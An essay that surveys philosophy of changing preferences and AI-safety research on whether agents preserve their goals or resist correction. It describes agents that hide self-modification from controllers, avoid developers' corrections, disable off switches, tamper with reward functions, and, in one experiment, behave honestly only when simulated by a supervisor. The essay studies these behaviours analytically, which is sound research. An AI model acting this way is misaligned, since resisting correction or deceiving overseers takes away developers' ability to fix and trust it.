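Software might be able to choose its own β, which people can't do. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, consider an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with intellectual abilities at least as broad as a person's. Such a system could treat its later selves as other agents and change their preferences to improve their behaviour.

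In one example, an agent gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t). On Tuesday it will choose between a reward of 16 that day and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. On Monday it values these at 8 and 10, so it plans to wait. On Tuesday it values them at 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. To prevent this, the agent can change its weights on Monday to 1/(1 + t + m), where m is the number of days since the change. On Tuesday m is 1, so the two rewards are still worth 8 and 10. The agent waits without needing willpower, because its Tuesday preferences now favour the plan. After the change, the ratio between the weights on any two dates stays constant, which satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition for time-consistency.

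The change fixes Monday's weights for every date, including Monday's bias towards itself. The agent stays impatient on Monday, when it counts that day twice as much as the next, but becomes more patient afterwards. A hundred days later, it counts the current day only about 1 percent more than the next. If the agent had waited until Tuesday to make the change, it would have fixed Tuesday's weights instead and taken the 16. Its later choices therefore depend on when it makes the change, which may be accidental.

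In its general form, Miller and Yampolskiy's proposal is that an AGI could make its later utility function depend entirely on what its earlier self would have wanted. This would lock in the agent's goals as well as how it weighs outcomes at different dates, so it would also preserve any mistake in those goals.

They give six reasons why an AGI might not rewrite itself, or might delay doing so:

- Its creators may have prevented it from changing its utility function.
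- It may dislike changing its preferences, or be unable to do so without giving up some of its goals.
- It may prefer to restrain its later self in other ways, for instance by making that self less intelligent or corrupting its information, so that it defers to its predecessor.
- It may not want to reveal the ability while people can still control it.
- It may have more urgent things to do, since even a few nanoseconds' delay could put some resources of the expanding universe permanently out of reach.
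- It may lack a reliable clock, because time passes at different rates for copies of it that travel at very different speeds.

A naive AGI would have no reason to rewrite itself either, because it wouldn't expect its preferences to change.

Their argument that an AGI would probably be time-inconsistent in the first place is weaker. They reason that most ways of discounting are inconsistent, so a utility function that emerges unpredictably from an AGI's code almost certainly would be too. But a training process doesn't pick discount functions at random, so the fact that most are inconsistent is little evidence of which one it would produce. They also urge programmers who can choose an AGI's utility function to choose a time-consistent one from the start, and this advice doesn't depend on the argument.

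### When the plan is mistaken

Resolve and rewriting both give an earlier self power over a later one. That helps if the later self would otherwise give in to present bias, but it does harm if the earlier self was wrong. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent whose reward function favors a shorter waiting list, and the agent plans to remove every patient who fails to answer a letter. The developers notice and replace the reward function with one that favors treating more patients.

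A resolute agent could accept the new reward function without resistance and still go on removing patients, because that was the plan. Developers who inspected its reward function would find the right one in place, but they would also have to cancel the plan to stop the removals. An agent that had rewritten itself to serve its original preferences would be even harder to correct, because it would treat the new function as a departure from what its earlier self wanted.

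Holton allows a resolute person to reconsider when she learns something important, and Gauthier allows her to drop a commitment that has left her worse off than if she had made none. Neither exception clearly covers the hospital's agent. The plan is working by the standard of the agent's original goal, and the new reward function resembles a temptation because it would make the agent want something that defeats the plan. The agent would need some standard other than its original goal to recognise the change as a correction.

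## When should an agent trust the values it will have later?

Even with a perfect forecast of its new reward function, the hospital's agent would not have known whether to welcome the change. Philosophers have made more progress on the same problem for beliefs, where an agent expects to change its mind and must decide how much that should affect what it believes now.

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. It concerns credences, which are degrees of belief between 0 (certainty that a claim is false) and 1 (certainty that it is true). If Cr₀ is an agent's credence now and Cr₁ its credence later, Reflection requires, for any claim A and any number r, that

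Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r

An agent that obeys this rule treats its later self as an expert. If it is sure that its credence in rain at the weekend will be 0.8 tomorrow, its credence should be 0.8 today. If it doesn't know what its credence will be tomorrow, its credence today should be the average of the possible values, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

### Later selves that know less

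Reflection is good advice when the later self has all the evidence of the earlier one and some more. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects cases where it doesn't. In one, from David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If someone knows she will take it this evening, then under Reflection she should already be 99 percent sure that she can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a woman is eating spaghetti and expects to forget the meal. Later she will remember only that she has spaghetti one evening in ten, so her credence that she had it that evening will be 0.1. Under Reflection, she should adopt that credence while she is still eating. *Diachronic Rationality* (Maher 1992) gives a more ordinary example of a person who knows that ten drinks would make her unable to drive safely but sure that she could.

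Van Fraassen (1995) noted that most of these examples resemble the story of Odysseus and the Sirens, and he answered them with a more general version of the principle. Briggs instead restricts the principle, so that an agent must defer to its later credence only if it is certain that it will update by conditionalisation and that the evidence it updates on will be true. Under conditionalisation, the standard rule for updating, an agent that learns E changes its credence in A to its earlier credence in A given E. Forgetting breaks the first condition. LSQ breaks the first if it makes people believe more than their evidence supports, and the second if it works by giving them false evidence.

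Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs adds a version for agents with doubts:

Cr₀(A, given that Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

D is how far the agent expects r to exceed what its evidence will support. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that a magician named Persi knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will make you certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a 5 percent chance that he doesn't know but guessed correctly. Your present credence in heads, given that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95. Your later credence of 1 will be too high by 0.05, which is D.

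An agent that has forgotten something should defer to its earlier self. If the woman who ate the spaghetti has forgotten the meal but finds a note about it in her own handwriting, she should believe the note. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, has a forward-looking principle for favourable changes and a backward-looking one for unfavourable changes such as forgetting. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, goes further and denies that one's later self has any special standing. He holds that, for judging rationality, the relation between a person today and the same person tomorrow is no different from the relation between two people. A later self would then deserve trust on the same terms as anyone else who might know more.

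### Four sources of advice

Suppose an AI assistant has a credence of 0.6 that the person it serves wants A rather than B. It can consult one of four sources before it acts.

| Source | Later credence | Average later credence | What the assistant should think now, given that later credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person, who answers truthfully | 1 or 0 | 0.6 | 1 or 0 |
| A sales page that always has the same effect | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
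| A go-between who is honest half the time and otherwise always says "A" | 1 or 0 | 0.8 | 0.75 or 0 |
| A random device that says "A" 60 percent of the time | 1 or 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 either way |

If the assistant asks the person, it expects to end up at 1 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. The average is 0.6, which is where it started. It knows that it will change its mind but can't predict the direction.

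The sales page will raise the assistant's credence to 0.9 whether the person wants A or B. The assistant can predict this increase, and because it would happen in either case, the new credence is no evidence of what she wants. Briggs's formula gives r − D = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the assistant should stay at 0.6.

The go-between also pushes the assistant's credence upwards on average, but what he says carries some evidence. If the assistant will believe him completely, it has an 80 percent chance of ending up certain of A. The person wants A in three quarters of those cases, so the later self deserves some trust. The random device's errors in each direction balance, so the assistant's later credence would average 0.6, the same as its present credence. That doesn't make the device reliable, because an assistant that believed it would become certain of something about which it had learned nothing.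 The assistant must therefore consider how likely A is given each possible later credence, as Reflection's formula does, and not just check that its later credences average out to the present one.

A predictable change in belief doesn't always mean that the agent's later self is unreliable. Luc Bovens describes a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has strong evidence for a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs concludes that if the scientist expects to get good evidence and respond to it soundly, she should lower her confidence now, after which she no longer expects it to fall.

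The sales page also lets a trader take money from the assistant. Before the assistant reads the page, the trader buys a ticket from it for $0.60 that pays $1 if the person wants A. Afterward, he sells it an identical ticket for $0.90. The two payouts cancel, so the assistant loses $0.30 whether or not the person wants A. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and van Fraassen used one to defend Reflection.

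Maher replied that an agent would see these bets coming and refuse the first. Refusing it would make the assistant's loss uncertain but no smaller on average, because the assistant would still pay $0.90 later for a ticket it now values at $0.60. Raising its credence to 0.9 today wouldn't help, since it would then overpay today. It would do better not to read the page, or to arrange not to bet afterwards. Maher holds that an agent may rationally foresee a change that violates Reflection, but that under suitable conditions it is irrational to bring one about.

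Briggs agrees that the bets don't show that the assistant's present beliefs are incoherent. They show self-doubt, meaning that the assistant suspects its beliefs are, or will become, incoherent. *Diachronic Dutch Books*, a reply to Briggs, objects that Briggs's test for distinguishing self-doubt from incoherence classes some cases of self-doubt as incoherence.

### The young Russian

The assistant's present and later credences are both about what the person wants, which is a matter of fact. When an agent's own values change, there may be no such fact to show which self is right.

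Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, imagined a young socialist nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse, even if he later begs her. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and if he loses them he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document.

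Parfit contrasts this with a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. The friend can ignore the smoker's later pleas because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, as the Sirens' song clouded Odysseus's. But the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly, and most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from promises they made to him. The wife can consistently hold him to the document only if she thinks she made her promise to somebody else.

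Parfit thinks that what matters in a person's survival is the links between different parts of a life, such as memories, intentions and lasting traits of character. These links vary in strength, and where they are weak, it may be natural to speak of an earlier and a later self, as historians speak of Imperial Russia and the Soviet Union. The wife may then feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she married, and that the older man can't speak for him.

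Parfit (1984) retold the story in *Reasons and Persons* with one word added. The young man now asks his wife to regard the older one as his "corrupted later self". "Corrupted" is accurate by the young man's values, but the older man could say just as confidently that he has outgrown a foolish enthusiasm, and nothing in the story settles which of them is right.

Dividing the young man into two selves also weakens his own case. If his ideals fade before he inherits, then by his own account the land will belong to someone else, and it isn't clear what entitles him to give it away. If he is the same man throughout, he can release his wife from her promise. *Parfit and the Russians* (1989) likewise argues that the case is more complex than Parfit supposed, and that living in his world might be far harder than he allowed.

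### What does prudence require?

A familiar answer is that a prudent person gives equal weight to every part of her life. Thomas Nagel defended a version of this in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), arguing that reasons are timeless. On his view, someone who will need to speak Italian in Rome in six weeks has a reason to start learning it now, whether or not she currently wants to.

This works well when the later need doesn't conflict with anything she now values. Parfit denies that it extends to values, ideals and moral beliefs. The young Russian's socialism gives him reasons to act now. If he changes his mind, he will have contrary reasons then, but they don't apply now. Parfit also questions whether future desires must count as much as present ones. Few people think they have a reason to fulfil desires that they have lost for good. He asks why, if it matters that a desire is past,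 it can't also matter that a desire is still in the future.

The problem is harder when the agent's choice determines which values it will have. In *Prudence* (1980), Phillip Bricker treated prudence as a way of reconciling a person with her world, either by changing the world or by changing what she wants. But if only the match between her wants and the world mattered, prudence would recommend a drug that made her content with whatever she already had. Most people would refuse it, which suggests that they also care about how they come to be satisfied.

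L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), added that a person may be unable to work out the value of the later life. Some experiences, such as having a first child, teach people something they couldn't have learned any other way and also change what they care about. In Paul's best-known example, a person can become a vampire, and everyone who has done so recommends it. But becoming a vampire might make people approve of being one whatever the life was like. Their approval would then be no better evidence than the sales page's 0.9. Paul suggests that a person facing such a choice can decide by asking whether she wants to discover what the new life and preferences will be like.

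In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Richard Pettigrew proposes that an agent count the values of all its past, present and future selves. The agent multiplies the value each self gives to an outcome by a weight for that self, then adds up the results. Suppose the Russian will be a socialist for 10 more years and then a contented landowner for 30. Each year as a socialist, he values giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0. Each year as a landowner, he values giving it away at 0 and keeping it at 8. If every year has the same weight, giving the land away scores 100 and keeping it scores 240, so he should keep it. If each year as a landowner has a quarter of the weight of a year as a socialist, keeping it scores only 60, and he should give it away.

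The weights therefore decide the case, so they need a justification of their own. If the young socialist sets them by his ideals, he will give the landowner no weight, and the landowner, by his own ideals, will give the socialist none. The socialist could instead make the weights fall as the links between the selves weaken, as Parfit's view might suggest. But those links weaken with any change, good or bad, so a cruel man who becomes kind would discount his later self as heavily as a kind man who becomes cruel. The sum also assumes that the landowner's 8 and the socialist's 10 are on the same scale, which neither of them is well placed to judge.

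### Learning, endorsed change and corruption

Two later selves might hold the same values, even though one acquired them through years of reflection and the other from a drug. An agent that weights later selves only by their distance from its current self would give both the same weight. To decide which to trust, it must be able to distinguish learning, endorsed change and corruption.

Learning leaves the goal unchanged, as in the case of the cancelled concert. The assistant that asks the person what she wants is also learning. In endorsed change, the goal changes in a way the agent already approves of, as when a woman takes a course in opera hoping to come to love it. In corruption, the goal changes in a way the agent would reject if it understood what was happening, such as through a drug or an instruction that a stranger has hidden in a document the agent is reading.

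An agent has to judge the process that changes its values to tell endorsed change from corruption. The direction of the change isn't enough, because the opera student and someone about to take a drug can predict equally well how their preferences will change. Later approval isn't enough either, since both may be delighted with the result.

Briggs gives the example of a student, undecided about God, who is considering a PhD at a university where all the professors hold that people may choose what to believe. She expects that studying there would leave her 90 percent confident that God exists. If she thinks the university would ruin her standards of evidence, she should ignore the forecast. If she thinks it would teach her to notice good evidence that she now misses, learning that she will become 90 percent confident should make her 90 percent confident now. If she expects some of each, she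 should raise her confidence part of the way.

It is hard to say whether present bias is an error or a change in values. It would be closer to an error if people gave the future less weight only because they pictured it less vividly, as Plato thought. Parfit suggests an experiment to test this. A volunteer imagines a certain pain and a certain pleasure as vividly as he can before he knows when either will occur. On hearing that the pain would be immediate and the pleasure a year away, he narrowly prefers to have neither. Parfit thinks he may well accept both when he hears that the dates are reversed. He had fully imagined both experiences before he knew the dates, so a failure of imagination can't explain the change. If Parfit is right about how people would respond, an agent can't dismiss its later impatience as confusion. It can still resist that impatience, by resolve or with a lock, but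 its reason would be that it prefers its present ranking.

An agent that judges every process by its present goal will treat any correction of that goal as corruption, as the hospital's agent would. Some AI designs avoid part of this problem by treating corrections as evidence about a goal that never changes, so that accepting a correction is a form of learning. Otherwise, the agent needs a standard for the process itself, for example that the people responsible for the agent made the change openly and knew what they were doing. A simpler standard, such as accepting any change made through the developers' account, would let the hospital correct the agent, but it would also let anyone who had stolen the password change the agent's goal.

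## What does an AI agent do when it ignores, or foresees, changes to its goals?

An agent whose goal is to win chess games will probably win more of them if it keeps that goal. Omohundro (2007) used this kind of reasoning in *The Basic AI Drives* to predict that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. He called this tendency a drive, meaning that a system will have it unless its designers counteract it. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, his example is an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against its original goal, so while it still loves books, it has a strong reason to keep the arsonist away from its code.

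Omohundro applied the argument to systems of any design that have some ability to model the future effects of their actions. This requires the agent to predict that a later self with a new goal will act differently, and to judge those later actions by the goal it has now. If it didn't predict the difference, it would see no harm in the arsonist's change. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then might count burning books as a good outcome.

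### Three ways to score the future

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes these conditions. At each step, an agent in the model chooses both what to do in the world and which utility function it will have at the next step. A utility function scores outcomes, much as a reward function does. No real agent can rewrite itself this freely. The model is meant to show whether an agent would do so if it could.

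How an agent handles changes to its goals depends on which utility function it uses to score the future and which policy, or rule for choosing an action in every situation, it expects to follow then. A "hedonistic" agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function and assumes it will keep following its present policy. A "realistic" agent also uses its present utility function, but expects its later actions to follow whatever policy it has by then.

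The paper's example is a chess-playing agent that submits its moves as text and wants the rewards it gets for winning. Its designers hope it will look for good moves, but it discovers a bug that lets it type a command replacing its utility function with one that gives the top score whatever happens.

Suppose the agent has 100 games left and scores one point for each win. It would win 60 games if it kept trying, but only 10 if it stopped caring about winning and played any legal move.

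| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects to act by | Value of keeping its goal | Value of typing the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | later utility function | either policy | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | present utility function | present policy | 60 | 60 |
| Realistic | present utility function | later policy | 60 | 10 |

Everitt and colleagues prove a theorem about each agent. The hedonistic agent can never do better than to give itself the constant utility function. In their model, each step scores at most 1 and counts γ times as much as the step before, so no future can be worth more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). With the constant function, every future reaches this maximum, whatever policy the agent expects to follow afterwards. This agent would take the drug that makes people content with whatever they have. Afterwards, it might care only about surviving to keep receiving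 its scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not mind being switched off.

The ignorant agent is indifferent to being modified. It gives the same value to any two plans that make the same moves in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. It therefore has no reason either to look for the command or to avoid typing it. A Mars rover that planned this way might drive into a rock and damage its own computer, because it would expect its present policy to steer it just as well afterwards.

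The realistic agent changes itself only in ways that are harmless by its original utility function. Suppose a new policy would act worse, by that standard, after some observation that might come next. The agent could take the same action now and keep its old policy, which would do at least as well after every observation and better after that one. Because every possible observation has a nonzero probability in the model, keeping the old policy has higher expected utility. The same reasoning applies at every later step. The agent can still rewrite its code to run faster, for example, if it continues to act equally well. It might even adopt a policy with absurd instructions for situations it will never reach.

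Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already proved that a realistic agent would not modify itself, but he assumed that it would change its policy only for a strict improvement. He thought this reasonable because an agent has no reason to make a change that gains it nothing. However, the assumption also protects the ignorant agent, which always values typing the command and not typing it equally, at 60. Hibbard's result therefore shows that an agent can be optimal without modifying itself, whereas the later theorem shows that every optimal realistic agent is safe from harmful changes, however it breaks ties.

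In terms of time-inconsistency, the ignorant agent resembles the naive ticket-holder, and the realistic agent resembles the sophisticated one. The hedonistic agent resembles neither, because both ticket-holders judge the future by the preferences they have when they choose.

The theorem about realistic agents doesn't guarantee good behaviour. The chess agent wants the rewards the chess program sends it, so it could tamper with the program without changing its own utility function. A realistic agent also preserves its goal whether or not the goal is good. If its designers made a mistake in the utility function, it will resist their attempts to fix the mistake. If they built it to revise its utility function as it learns what people want, it will prefer to stop learning. It may even stop exploring (trying actions that look worse in order to learn about the world), because exploring usually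 lowers the score it expects.

### When people change the reward function

The 2016 model covers only the changes an agent makes to itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) also considers a user who can update the reward function while the agent is running. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose actions that bring it as much reward as possible.

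A standard reinforcement learning agent tries to maximise the rewards it will actually observe. If S_t is the state of the world at time t, and Θ_t is the reward function in place at that time, the agent maximises the sum over future times of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

It can increase this sum by improving the world or by tampering with later reward functions, so it has much the same motive as the hedonistic agent. To remove that motive, the designers can have the agent at time k score every future state by the reward function it has at time k:

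R(S_t; Θ_k)

Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a machine that can rewrite its own code. A later reward function can no longer raise the score, because the score depends on Θ_k, which is already set when the agent chooses.

This formula doesn't settle which states the agent should expect. A TI-considering agent (TI stands for time-inconsistency) is the realistic agent under another name. It predicts that its action at each later time will serve the reward function it has then. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will serve Θ_k.

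The TI-considering agent's first action can affect its second reward function. That function determines its second action, which changes the state that the first reward function scores. The agent can therefore keep its later actions useful to its present goal by protecting its reward function. The TI-ignoring agent chooses as if its second reward function had no effect on its second action, so it has no reason to protect or change that function.

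### Rocks and diamonds

The paper illustrates all this with a small grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At every step its reward is

Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds, so Θ_diamond should be 1 and Θ_rock should be −1. The agent starts with a mistaken reward function that favours rocks. If it visits the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. Two other squares each flip one of the numbers between 1 and −1 when the agent steps on them.

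A standard agent avoids the user, sets both numbers to 1 and collects rocks as well as diamonds. This gets it the most reward, even though the user never wanted rocks.

The TI-considering agent scores the future by its present reward function, so it gains nothing from making diamonds count. It predicts that if it meets the user, it will stop collecting rocks and so score lower by that function. It therefore goes around the user, leaves the switches alone and collects rocks.

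The TI-ignoring agent also sets out to collect rocks. It has no reason to go around the user, so it passes her square and gets the correction. It then collects diamonds, as she intended.

The TI-ignoring agent does what the user wants here partly because of where she is standing. It would have no reason to take a detour to reach her, or to avoid a switch on its shortest route to the rocks. If the correction came later, the agent might also waste effort by pushing several rocks into the goal area and then having to drag them out to make room for diamonds.

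### What the agents' indifference depends on

Everitt and colleagues need three assumptions to show that a TI-considering agent's only possible reason to influence its reward function is to preserve it. The TI-ignoring agent's indifference depends on the first and third assumptions.

The first assumption is that the reward function is private and affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can inspect it, an agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function* (2020) suggests that if others could at least partly observe an artificial general intelligence's goals, it might change them to bargain more effectively, make promises and threats, or resist blackmail. Omohundro had allowed for a similar exception, in which an agent might start to value retaliation, even when it harms itself by retaliating, and reveal this to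 its rivals so that they leave it alone.

The second is that the reward function carries no information about how the world will behave. A TI-considering agent that wants to know whether the user is nearby might briefly alter its reward function to see whether she comes to change it back. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't have this motive if it also plans as if its later selves won't observe their reward functions.

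The third assumption is that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not which reward function the agent will have. Another of Omohundro's exceptions breaks this assumption. An agent that wanted its stored utility function to equal zero for as long as possible would do best to overwrite that function. He thought nobody was likely to want such a system. His remaining exception is an agent that deletes part of a very large utility function to free up storage. That breaks the privacy assumption, because the space the function takes up affects what else the agent can do.

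Even when the assumptions hold, the TI-considering agent objects to a change only if the new reward function would make it act in a way that its current one ranks lower. If the user doubled all its rewards, for example, it would keep making the same choices, so it would have no reason to stop her.

### One unit for a new goal

A stranger can exploit a TI-ignoring agent by paying it to accept a new goal. Suppose that, measured by its present goal, the agent's future work is worth 100 units if it keeps that goal and 0 if it adopts the stranger's. The stranger offers it 1 unit, on the same measure, to let him install the new goal.

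The TI-ignoring agent adds the payment of 1 to the 100 it plans to produce afterwards, so it values accepting at 101. Refusing is worth 100, so it accepts. Judged by the goal it had when it accepted, it ends up with only 1. The TI-considering agent knows it would lose the 100 by accepting, so it values the offer at 1 and refuses.

Now suppose the developers want to install the new goal because they have found a mistake in the old one. They offer no payment, and the agent can avoid the update by spending 1 unit to disconnect itself.

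| Choice | Value to the TI-ignoring agent | Value to the TI-considering agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the stranger's goal for 1 | 101 | 1 |
| Refuse the stranger | 100 | 100 |
| Allow the developers' correction | 100 | 0 |
| Spend 1 to avoid the correction | 99 | 99 |

The TI-considering agent disconnects itself and would have given up almost 100 to do so. The TI-ignoring agent stays connected, and the developers correct it. Foreseeing changes to its goals therefore protects the TI-considering agent from the stranger but also leads it to resist its developers. Neither agent considers who is making the change or why.

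But the TI-ignoring agent doesn't welcome correction. If it had to spend 1 unit to reach the developers, it would compare 99 with 100 and stay away. They could get it to come by paying it 2, just as the stranger could. The earlier result that it has no reason to influence its reward function doesn't protect it from such offers. If the stranger pays only after he has seen the new goal in place, the reward function is no longer private. If he pays the agent merely to plug in a memory stick, it accepts the change of goal along with the payment, though it has no interest in the change itself.

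The TI-considering agent's protection depends on the accuracy of its forecast, because it accepts any offer larger than the loss it predicts. If it wrongly believed that the new goal would leave 99.5 of its 100 units intact, it would expect to lose only half a unit and would accept the offer of 1 unit. Like the nearly sophisticated borrower, it could lose almost everything by being certain of a slightly wrong forecast.

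A standard agent would treat the two offers differently again, because it scores the future by the new goal and so goes along with any change that makes reward easier to get. It would switch to the stranger's goal without payment if it expected to collect 200 units of reward under that goal, and it would avoid the developers' correction if it expected only 50 under theirs.

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the choice between TI-considering and TI-ignoring agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also discuss designs that treat corrections as evidence, which are one of several attempts to avoid this choice.

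### An agent can know about a change and still ignore it

The naive ticket-holder loses money only because she wrongly predicts her own preferences. A TI-ignoring agent might seem to make the same kind of mistake, which it would stop making if it knew how its preferences would change.

Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that an agent could have an accurate model of the world, including the ways in which it might be modified, and still score its options as if its goal would never change. Suppose the hospital's agent knows that the developers will replace its reward function on Friday. If asked, it correctly says that from then on it will try to treat more patients. But on Thursday it still takes the first step of the month-long plan that would best shorten the waiting list if it kept its present goal throughout, even though it knows it won't keep that goal.

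Meacham's alcoholic is in a similar position when she follows the cohesive rule and goes to the bar expecting to drink.

Warning such an agent about the stranger wouldn't help, because it could correctly predict that its present goal will lose 100 units and still take the 1 unit. A TI-ignoring agent and a TI-considering agent may describe their futures identically but use those forecasts differently when they choose, so an observer can't tell from an agent's forecasts whether it will resist correction.

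This separation between knowing and choosing means that designers don't have to hide a capable system's retraining from it. But they then have to train the system towards a hypothetical goal, whereas ordinary training rewards an agent for what really happens, including the effects of being changed.

### Which learning algorithms ignore interference?

Agents that learn by trial and error can learn to ignore changes to their goals, or to take them into account, without anyone having chosen which. Most of the evidence comes from research on interruptions, in which a person temporarily overrides an agent's actions but leaves its reward function unchanged. Interruptions and goal changes pose a similar planning problem, because in both cases something other than the agent's present policy will control what it does later.

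*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside, which is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets nothing. A trip outside therefore earns an average of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors. The person only wanted to keep the robot dry, but accidentally taught it to avoid the more important job.

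Whether the robot learns this lesson depends on how it estimates the value of going out. Two common algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table with a value for each action in each situation. After each action, they revise its value towards the reward just received plus γ times the value of what comes next. They measure the second part differently:

- Q-learning uses the value of the best action available next.
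- Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent actually takes next.

Suppose γ is close to 1 and the table treats being shut down as one of the robot's own actions. Outside, carrying a box is worth 1 and shutting down is worth 0. A robot using Q-learning values going out at about 1, however often people stop it, because carrying a box is the best action there. A robot using Sarsa averages over the actions it actually takes, so it values going out at about 0.5 and stays inside.

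Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is "safely interruptible", meaning that in the long run it learns the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. In practice, the interruption has to reach the algorithm as if the agent had chosen a different action, because Q-learning would learn to avoid an event in its environment that lowered its reward, such as rain destroying a box. People also mustn't interrupt the agent every time at first, or it may never find out what it would have gained by continuing, but the probability of interruption can rise towards 1 as it learns.

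The learning algorithm Sarsa isn't safely interruptible, but a small change makes it so. When a person overrides the agent, the modified algorithm updates its table with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the one the person imposed. A great ability to learn does not by itself make an agent resist interruption. Orseau and Armstrong also show how to make an idealised agent safely interruptible in a weaker sense, even though it can learn to behave well in any deterministic environment that a computer could simulate.

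Q-learning ignores interference, while Sarsa doesn't. Q-learning is also "off-policy", meaning it can learn about one policy while following another, whereas Sarsa is "on-policy" and learns about the policy it follows. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, show that this second difference doesn't explain the first, contrary to what earlier researchers had suggested. They compared two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Empirical Sarsa" updates its table with the next action that really happened, and "Virtual Sarsa" with one drawn from the agent's own policy, as in Orseau and Armstrong's repair. Virtual Sarsa ignored interference just as Q-learning did.

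They also tested an evolution strategy, a method that tries variations on a whole policy and favours those that earn the most. It compares policies by their total reward, regardless of how that reward comes about, so it takes account of any interference that affects the total. Two of their tests used small grids from earlier work. In one, a supervisor might stop the agent from moving unless the agent first disabled its off switch. In the other, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves would be random.

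| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |
| Evolution strategy | yes | no |

No algorithm behaved well in both grids. An agent that ignores the loss of control over its later actions leaves the off switch alone, but it also does not avoid getting drunk. The off-switch results were a little unstable, since individual runs of Virtual Sarsa sometimes changed strategy late in training.

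A third experiment gave the agents a chance to deceive their supervisor. Each agent could do a task in a simulation or in reality, either honestly or by exploiting a flaw in the reward function. The reward for honest work was 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while the reward for exploiting the flaw was 1 in the simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever an agent chose reality, the supervisor first simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw in the simulation, the supervisor made the agent abort, with a penalty of 3.

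Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa kept choosing reality, tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, and were caught each time. Empirical Sarsa foresaw that it would be caught in reality, so it chose the simulation and exploited the flaw there for a reward of 1. The evolution strategy worked honestly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality, receiving the full reward of 3. All 100 training runs gave the same results. Langlois and Everitt argue that the two algorithms with the lowest rewards may be the best ones to have, because their failures make the flaw in the reward function obvious to the supervisor.

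These experiments used tiny environments in which the algorithms could train until their behaviour had mostly settled. They also concern agents whose actions people override, so they don't show that Q-learning ignores changes to its reward function. An ordinary Q-learning agent in the rocks-and-diamonds grid would learn from the rewards it observed, including those that came after it had flipped a switch. Unless its designers made it score the future by its present reward function, it would have the standard agent's reason to tamper. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions* therefore says only that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and that some variants of Sarsa may be naturally TI-considering.

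Designers can sometimes get the right behaviour in both grids by choosing which moves the agent records. In the whisky grid, Q-learning normally learns from the move the drunken agent actually made. If it recorded the move the agent had chosen instead, it would treat the stumbling as part of the environment and learn to avoid the whisky. In the off-switch grid, it would still record the moves actually made, and so would still ignore the supervisor. Someone must decide beforehand which kinds of interference the agent should plan around. The method also works only if the interference depends on what the agent has chosen to do in its current situation, which rules out a supervisor who first examines how the agent would behave in other situations.

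## Can an AI agent expect correction without resisting it or being exploited?

Suppose an AI agent runs a workshop and its goal is to make tables. There is a 90 percent chance that its developers will change its goal to making bowls tomorrow. Today it can give up 5 tables to build a jig, a tool for cutting table legs. The jig will yield 10 tables tomorrow if the agent's goal stays the same, but will be useless if the goal changes. The developers have buyers for today's tables either way.

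A TI-ignoring agent plans as if nobody will correct it, so it expects 10 tables from the jig and builds the jig. The true expectation is 0.1 × 10, or 1 table, so the agent has given up 5 tables for an expected 1. A TI-considering agent values the jig correctly and keeps the 5 tables. But if it could cut itself off from its developers by giving up 1 table, it would do that, build the jig and end up with 9. A better agent would turn down the jig and stay connected to its developers.

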